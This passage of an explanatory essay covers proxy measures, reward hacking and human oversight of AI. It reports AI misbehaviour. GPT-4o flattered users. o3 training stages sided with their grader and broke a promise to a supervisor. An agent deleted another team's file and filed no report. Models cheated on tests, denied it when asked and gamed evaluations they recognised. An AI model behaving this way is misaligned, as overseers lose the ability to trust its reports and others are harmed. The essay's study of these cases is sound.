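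According to *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, correcting the proxy would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm, which *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes as much fairer and more accurate. The better target improved both, whereas the kidney equation had involved a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. The figures come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so the gap may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

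Cost was clearly a bad proxy for need, but this case is a poor example of Goodhart's law. Cost understated Black patients' needs before anyone used it to rank them, so the algorithm could do harm without pushing the measure to an extreme. A person ranking patients by last year's bills would have made much the same mistake.

### Ranking posts by engagement

Social media platforms use AI to deal with information overload. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* reports that users of Twitter (now X) write about 400 million posts a day, but each user reads only a few hundred. The company sells advertising, so it wants to keep people on the platform. "Keep people entertained" is too vague an instruction for ranking posts, so the algorithm predicts engagement, meaning actions such as replying, sharing or lingering on a post.

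Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether this ranking gives people what they say they want. In February 2023, they collected two sets of posts for each of 806 American users: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, and the ten newest from accounts they followed. The users then answered questions about all the posts in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like them. The table gives the differences that Milli and colleagues found, in standard deviations:

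| Outcome | Algorithm's choice compared with newest posts |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the post | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such posts (all posts) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such posts (political posts) | −0.18 |

Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. So it succeeded on the company's measure, but users reported that it was barely better than a simple list of new posts, and worse for political posts. Economists often trust what people do over what they say, and some users may have been reluctant to admit that they enjoy angry posts, but someone can also stop to read an insult and sincerely wish she hadn't seen it.

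Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's posts by what that user said they wanted. The new ranking contained less anger and hostility, but mostly because it dropped posts from the other political side. Attacks on that side stayed about as common. What people say they want is therefore an imperfect measure too. Choosing the less hostile post whenever a user rated two equally avoided much of this problem, but someone first had to decide that hostility was bad.

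*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests how the mismatch may arise. The study compared the values that 715 American users said they held, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts. Users' values correlated moderately with those in posts from accounts they followed (0.30 on average), but negatively with what the algorithm promoted from among those posts (−0.15).

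Replies may be part of the cause, because people often reply to posts they object to. Twitter's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, a post with a 30% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.30 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.57. A post with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply scores 1.13, so the post less likely to be liked ranks higher. If users reply to it, the algorithm learns to show them similar posts. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation causally, and in a second study the correlation was slightly positive for Republicans.

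Engagement ranking fits Goodhart's law better than the health algorithm does, because the system keeps optimising and its rankings affect the user behaviour it learns from. But the outcome is much milder than the theorem's worst case. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's posts overall, and Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect on political hostility within three months.

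### An update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April and gives its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

During reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

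A change in the weights can be enough to make a flattering answer beat a frank one, even if nobody at the company wants flattery. Suppose the frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while the flattering one scores 6 and 9. With 80% of the weight on the main signal, the frank answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6, but with equal weights the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5.

OpenAI's first explanation for GPT-4o's sycophancy, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user may enjoy being told to quit her job and give the answer a thumbs-up, then a month later regret following the advice, but the rating records only her first reaction.

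This case is close to what the theory describes, since training raised a measured quantity while something the measure left out got worse. But OpenAI was giving an early assessment of its own mistake and had changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured flattery. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. The company later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block a release even when the numbers are good.

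The testers noticed something that the numbers didn't show, which supports relying on human judgement. But they mostly worried about tone and style and did not identify the flattery. OpenAI also doesn't say how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, so we can't tell how far to trust their unease. The thumbs-up ratings were also human judgements, and adding more of them to the training probably made the model worse.

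### A model that sides with its grader

An automated grader often scores a model's outputs in reinforcement learning. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred coding style A and users preferred style B. The other copy's documents reversed this. They then calculated

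R(grader prefers A, users prefer B) − R(grader prefers B, users prefer A),

where R is how often a copy writes in style A. The result is positive if the model follows the grader, negative if it follows users and zero if it ignores both.

They applied the method to four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later stages increasingly favoured the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. The results changed comparatively little from stage to stage when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

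Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then decide whether to break the promise in order to finish its task. It broke the promise at these rates:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version did what the grader rewarded in both conditions, even when that meant being honest against the leadership's wishes. It had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any of the documents, so the documents did not make it more dishonest. Its behaviour changed greatly when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

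In the hospital ward example, the scheduling system optimised for hours of treatment because its designers set that target, but nobody told o3 to put the grader's approval above its developers' wishes. It appears to have learned to do this because the behaviour earned high scores on many different tasks. The model's written reasoning sometimes noted the conflict before it chose the grader's approval, so a lack of information about what the developers wanted can't fully explain the result.

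The finding comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the increase was weaker in some tests than in others. It also concerns unfinished versions of a model much older than today's best, so it can't show how released models behave. But the method passed a check on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. In one, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the other, it was 15, compared with 2.

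### Agents that cheat on tasks

This kind of cheating is called reward hacking because the agent earns a high score without doing the job properly. The security company Gray Swan began publishing its own measurements in December 2026. The reward-hacking test in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

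Cheating rates vary widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, nearly 80 times as often. Rates also vary widely within one company, since Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. The Ukrainian outlet InternetUA (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1% and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. Some of the strongest public models are among those that cheat least, which is good evidence that agents can become more capable without cheating frequently.

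The UK AI Security Institute had found a much narrower range in July. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of cybersecurity tests, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). The two sets of rates can't be compared directly because the models and tasks were different. Either rate is also a poor estimate of how often an agent will cheat at work, where some tasks offer no tempting shortcut and others offer several.

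Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the concern that such models may also cheat when more is at stake. The Redwood models provide some support for this. They had learned to tamper with coding tests, and they also became more responsive to the grader's preferences in coding style, which is unrelated to tampering. But following a style preference is very different from making a high-stakes decision.

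### Missing values or badly chosen measures

These cases can be read as showing that AI systems optimise without values, or that people chose bad measures and that better measures and better training largely fix the problem.

The second reading explains the health algorithm almost completely. People chose cost as the target, and a better target produced a better algorithm. It also explains much of what happened with social media, where people decided how much a reply should count. The US standards agency NIST similarly treats reward hacking as something developers must prevent by designing training tasks carefully. The low cheating rates suggest that some developers have learned to do this. Højmark and colleagues note that in June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate the evaluator METR had recorded for any public model in its standard set-up. By December, a newer OpenAI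 model had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's tests. These were different tests, but we would expect this change if training helps.

However, a low cheating rate is itself a measure, and a model that seeks its grader's approval has a reason to do well on it. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognised a choice between users and graders as a test and picked the answer they expected evaluators to reward. So a rate of 0.8% is strong evidence that a model rarely cheats under conditions like those of the test, but weaker evidence of what it would do if it believed nobody was checking.

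Knowing what is harmful also does not ensure good behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a UK AI Security Institute report, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that a model often took actions during a task that it said, when asked directly, would harm real people. This supports the first reading better than the second, because the model acted against a value it could state.

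"Without values" is probably too strong, though. Højmark and colleagues found that the early version of o3 broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents than before reading any. They suspect this is because both sets discussed honesty at length. If so, reminders of honesty affected the model somewhat, whichever side the grader took. The evidence suggests that training can greatly reduce visible cheating, but it does not yet suggest that training gives models reliable aims of their own.

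### What a person in charge would have caught

A doctor who checked the health algorithm's scores one patient at a time would probably have missed the problem, because a low score would have matched the patient's record of low spending. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that data scientists may not have realised how unequal access would affect the predictions, that compliance staff may not have known how to test for it, and that clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect too little treatment. These are guesses about what the staff knew, but researchers did find the error by comparing how ill Black and White patients were at the same score. Someone could also have caught it before the algorithm was built by using the bias checklist to ask whether the prediction target was an appropriate proxy for patients' needs.

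The people running social media platforms already knew that engagement was an imperfect measure. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop at which 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that many platforms had built predictions of users' survey answers into their rankings, and that doing so could improve user retention. The rankings still depend mainly on engagement. Survey answers are harder to use because they are much scarcer than clicks, but advertising also gives companies a reason to prefer clicks, and putting people in charge isn't enough to correct a measure that serves their interests.

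OpenAI's managers overruled a warning before release, then reversed the decision within days once they saw how the model behaved with the public. They could do so because flattery is easy to see in a conversation. The behaviour Højmark and colleagues reported would have been much harder to spot, since a manager who read only the model's ordinary test results could not have told whether it was serving the developers or the grader.

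Cheating agents are difficult to supervise for a similar reason. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked. According to 茄子, examining their written reasoning didn't reveal every case either. A manager who checked only whether the agent in Gray Swan's example had freed the space would have counted the job a success. To stop the deletion, she would have had to review it in advance and know that another team still needed the file.

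## Arguments and records on whether people keep the decision

A person can review an agent's actions in advance only if the agent has to wait for her. One way to guarantee this is to build no agents, only tools that inform people. Writers on AI have argued since at least 2012 about whether people could keep to that choice.

### Karnofsky's tools and Branwen's reply

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why he would not recommend the institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections was that it neglected AI that works as a tool. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but only scores the options and displays the best one, which he is free to ignore.

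In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action A would maximise some quantity P, given the data D. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while an agent carries out A. Programmers can usually separate calculating A from carrying it out, so he expected even very advanced AI to work as a tool. If it needed more data, it would report this and people would collect the data.

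Some people told Karnofsky that developers would build AI agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore advice on giving agents safe goals, so the remedy would be security measures to stop people from launching agents.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that ordinary competition would lead agent AIs to displace tool AIs. Part of his case is Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process gains when only some of its steps speed up. If a person's work takes a share *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast.

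Suppose an analysis takes nine hours and a person's review of it takes one. Dropping the review would save only 10% of the time. If AI cuts the analysis to six minutes, the whole job takes 66 minutes, and dropping the review would make it 11 times as fast. So the better the AI gets, the more a company gains in speed by removing the person. The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

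Branwen's best example is advanced chess, where people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used a program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters did well by choosing between moves that several programs suggested. Branwen says that from about 2007 human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games, and that people now mostly prepare the openings. Complementarity lasted for some years and then disappeared. But chess differs from choosing a cancer treatment because everyone agrees on the aim of a game, so no value judgement remained for people once the programs played better.

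Branwen also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose what to examine learns more from the same effort. For example, a diagnostic system that could order the next blood test would find out more than one limited to the existing record. He adds that an agent can always match a tool because it can choose to do nothing, though he acknowledges that this assumes it has learned when to do so. The agent in Gray Swan's test deleted the other team's file when it could have left it alone.

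Branwen has so far been right about what people would build. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that developers are turning their models into agents because users want it. Branwen's argument about speed is weaker where speed matters little. For example, a woman who waits a week for her mammogram result gains almost nothing from a reading that is ten minutes faster. He accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change, though he expects the pressure to continue.

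### Limited services and a guard for agents

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed a less strict alternative in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each with a limited task such as translating, designing a part, testing software or developing new services. Together they could do almost anything, but no single system would need broad, long-term goals. Some services might act without human approval, so people would keep control by limiting each task and deciding how to combine the services.

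This fits how companies already buy software, but it does not stop anyone from assembling the services into an agent. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* similarly objects that the methods behind a safe system would probably make a dangerous one easy to build. It also quotes Drexler on worries about agents: "their importance is assumed, not debated".

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but pursue no goals. It would have two parts, one that generates theories to explain data and one that uses those theories to assign probabilities to possible answers to a question. A prediction can influence events, as an election forecast may change how people vote, so the system could answer as if it did not exist or had no effect on the world.

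They suggest using it to help human scientists, to help build more powerful AI safely, and to guard against unsafe agents. As a guard, it would estimate the harm from each action an agent proposed and allow the action only if

P(harm | action) < ε,

where ε is the risk people are willing to accept. This partly answers Branwen, because it assumes that people will build agents and tries to make them safer without a human check on every step. But small risks add up. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each one falls just below a limit of 1 in 10,000, we would expect a harmful action about every ten days. Setting ε is a value judgement, and the guard must also understand plans that a very capable agent may have made hard to follow. Bengio and colleagues were describing a research plan, so there were no results to show whether it could.

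### Autopilots and heads-up displays

A system that never acts can still replace a person's judgement. *A Better Way to Think About AI* (Autor and Manyika, 2025) divides tools by whether they need the user's expertise. Automation tools, such as dishwashers and automatic gearboxes, replace that expertise, while collaboration tools, such as stethoscopes and chainsaws, are useless or dangerous without it. An AI that only reports a diagnosis is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, but Autor and Manyika would call it an automation tool if it is meant to do the radiologist's whole job.

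Their example of a bad combination is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little recent practice at flying by hand had to take over. The plane was still flyable, but amid a flood of warnings the crew put it into a stall and never worked out how to recover.

They contrast the autopilot with the heads-up display, a transparent screen that puts the plane's direction, pitch, speed and power in the pilot's line of sight. The pilot keeps flying, so she stays in practice and doesn't have to take over suddenly if the screen fails. They report fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with these displays than when an automatic system lands the plane. Pilots and automatic systems may land in different conditions, so this is weaker evidence than a trial would be.

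Autor and Manyika don't think collaboration is always better than automation. For example, people don't want to operate an office lift themselves. Their advice applies where full automation isn't yet possible and a person has to step in when the system fails. In 2025 they expected this to remain true of AI for most of the next decade. AI agents now often complete a day's software work by themselves, so the forecast already looks doubtful for some jobs.

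### Losing influence step by step

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument about competition beyond single jobs to whole societies. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed them. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create them and pass them on.

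AI could remove these needs one at a time. A company that keeps people in its decisions may lose business to one that doesn't. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to worry about what its citizens want. Each change makes the next one easier, as rich AI companies can lobby for favourable laws and popular culture may come to portray human decisions as a nuisance. All of this could happen without any AI seeking power, and each step could look sensible to whoever takes it.

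Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, replied in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their wages without losing their wealth. Someone would still own the companies and machines, and governments could tax the income from AI. Most people might lose influence, but owners and officials would keep theirs. He therefore thinks the convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment either require misaligned AI, which does not serve people's interests, or end with a few people holding most of the power.

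Ownership may protect people less than Davidson suggests, because it depends on a state to enforce it and because formal authority can outlast real power. Britain's tax office still collects money in the King's name, but the King doesn't decide how to spend it. However, his predecessors lost their powers through open conflict. Parliament's side fought a civil war against Charles I and beheaded him.

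Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the gradual scenarios leave out this sort of conflict. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the feedback always makes matters worse, and people never organise to stop it. This is a good objection to treating the scenario as a forecast, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed, particularly if strikes no longer cost employers anything.

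Davidson also argues that people could respond to the problem as it develops, since it would be gradual. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model that gives a reason to doubt this. In one version of the model, companies steadily reduce their share of human workers as AI improves. In another, companies that employ people survive until AI production becomes cheaper, and then the whole industry replaces its human workers. Unemployment might therefore rise slowly and then jump.

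His strongest point is that handing decisions to AI might be good for people if the AI really served their interests. Moor made a similar point about computers that drive more safely than people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. People delegate decisions all the time while keeping the means to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. Counting the decisions that AI makes can show where people are handing them over, but not whether people have been permanently disempowered.

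### What workers say about their own thinking

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at least once a week. The workers described 936 tasks they had done with it and reported thinking critically in about 60% of them. They reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI's ability to do a task, and more when they had more confidence in their own ability. They also said their thinking had shifted from gathering information to checking it, and from doing the task to supervising it.

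A survey can't establish that trust in AI makes people think less. Someone who asks a chatbot to put a list in alphabetical order may reasonably trust it and not think much. People's reports of their own thinking are also unreliable, since a worker who has stopped noticing errors won't report the ones she missed. The randomised experiments, in which AI advice made people far less willing to say "I don't know", are better evidence of cause. In the survey, workers reported noticing a similar pattern in their own jobs.

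### What conversations with Claude show

Usage records avoid the problem of memory. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic. They looked for conversations that could:

- leave the user with false beliefs,
- let the AI make the user's moral judgements, or
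- let the AI take over actions that ought to express the user's own values, such as writing to a partner.

This disempowerment is called "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do. Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in roughly 1,100 conversations (0.076%). The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000.

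About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% on health and under 1% on software. Some users repeatedly asked what messages to send to a romantic interest and when to send them, and seemed to use the text word for word. So people seem most likely to hand over their judgement on personal questions, where values matter most and answers can't be scored.

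The difference between topics is more reliable than the exact rate of severe cases. A Claude model rated the conversations, and in a check, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale, which is a loose standard for rare events. If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, such errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076% rated severe.

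Actual harm is harder to detect. About 0.048% of conversations contained signs that a user had adopted or acted on a false belief, and 0.018% that a user had acted against their values. For instance, some users regretted sending a message the AI had drafted and said "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed cases for moral judgements. They regard these figures as minimums, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

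Deferring to an AI is not always a loss. Sharma and colleagues note that patients often defer to doctors for good reasons. Sal could get Claude's help with a letter to her daughter and still mean every word of it.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. This resembles OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, where training on such ratings probably contributed to the model's flattery. These conversations also seemed to make up a growing share of those that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, since the people giving ratings may have changed.

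### Who plans and who carries out the work

At work, people appear to keep more of the decision. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. In a typical session, the person made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. This is close to the division of labour Licklider proposed in 1960. People who knew more about the subject got more work from Claude per instruction.

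Anthropic has also let teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR each analyse about 250,000 conversations. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* reports that more than half of the actionable conversations in Stanford's sample involved consequential tasks, and that the person usually led the work. The teams did not see the transcripts, so they depended on Anthropic's system to analyse them.

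Records of conversations also leave out much of what AI does for businesses. Anthropic's Economic Index of January 2026 found that people worked back and forth with Claude in just over half of chats, while businesses that connected their own software to Claude mostly gave it whole tasks. In a survey that Anthropic (2026) linked to usage records, the people who automated the most expected AI to take on more of their tasks within a year and were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. They don't seem to be giving up decisions reluctantly, though their optimism may prove wrong.

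Anthropic's research has changed faster. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Claude's share of projects can rise without people leading fewer of them. If people led 100 projects in both months and Claude led an additional 35 in August, Claude's share that month would be 26%. The phrase "under human supervision" also doesn't specify how closely anyone checked the work.

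People may also keep the planning partly out of habit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. If the score keeps rising, Branwen's argument will apply to planning as well as execution.

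Usage logs are good evidence of who gave the instructions and who did the work, but they can't show whether a person understood what she approved or could have refused it without falling behind her colleagues. Researchers would have to test her understanding and ask her whether she could have refused.

### Laws that require a person to oversee

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and overrule the system's output, and stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

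These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require, and that the policies help agencies justify using flawed systems. An agency can adopt an unreliable algorithm, cite the official who approves each decision as a safeguard, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

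Much of the evidence supports him. Most bail judges did worse by overriding an algorithm, and making people think before they saw an AI's advice only partly reduced automation bias. But child-welfare staff in Allegheny County caught many faulty scores when they could look up the facts. So oversight works under some conditions, but a law can't create those conditions just by requiring a person to be present.

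Under Green's alternative, a government agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its staff could oversee it as planned. The public would then review the case, and the agency could use the algorithm only with democratic approval.

This is a better rule because it would require testing the person and the algorithm together before anyone relied on them. It would also let the public decide whether a city should score defendants at all, which an official with a score on her screen can't do. But good evidence is slow to collect, and the AI may change in the meantime, as happened with the Swedish breast-screening trial. Green's proposal also covers only governments, so it would need changes to apply to a private employer.

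### AI meant to improve human reasoning

Laws on oversight mostly take people's reasoning as it is, but some projects try to improve it with software. They focus on things people do badly, such as forecasting or reaching agreement. The Future of Life Foundation, a nonprofit, has supported a group of fellows to build such tools. This approach is broader than looking for tasks an AI could do in a person's place, but only a few tools of this kind have measured results.

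In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people six forecasting questions and access to an AI assistant. People whose assistant followed the methods of superforecasters were more accurate than a control group with a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts. A second assistant, which the researchers had made overconfident, helped by a similar amount, and the overall gains were between 24% and 28%. Talking through a question may have helped people even when the advice was poor, or both assistants may have supplied better forecasts than people would have made alone. Everyone had some AI, so the study didn't compare either group with people working without it.

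*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, describes an AI mediator for small groups discussing divisive political questions. Each member wrote an opinion, and the AI drafted possible group statements. It predicted how each member would rank the drafts and chose the one with the most support. The members then criticised it, and the AI revised it. People preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups became less divided. The AI was still optimising a proxy, because a statement can win support by being vague, but members could object to vagueness when they criticised the draft.

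*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, reports the most lasting result. In the study, 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 then argued against that evidence in a short conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A fact-checker examined a sample of the AI's claims and found almost all of them true.

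The researchers had instructed the AI to argue for a conclusion they had chosen, so it was persuading participants as well as helping them reason. Someone else could instruct a model to argue for a falsehood. But participants also became less inclined to believe conspiracy theories that the conversation hadn't covered. They may have become better at judging evidence, or they may just have become warier of anything that sounded like a conspiracy. Testing them on unfamiliar claims about other subjects, with no AI to consult, would help to distinguish between these explanations.
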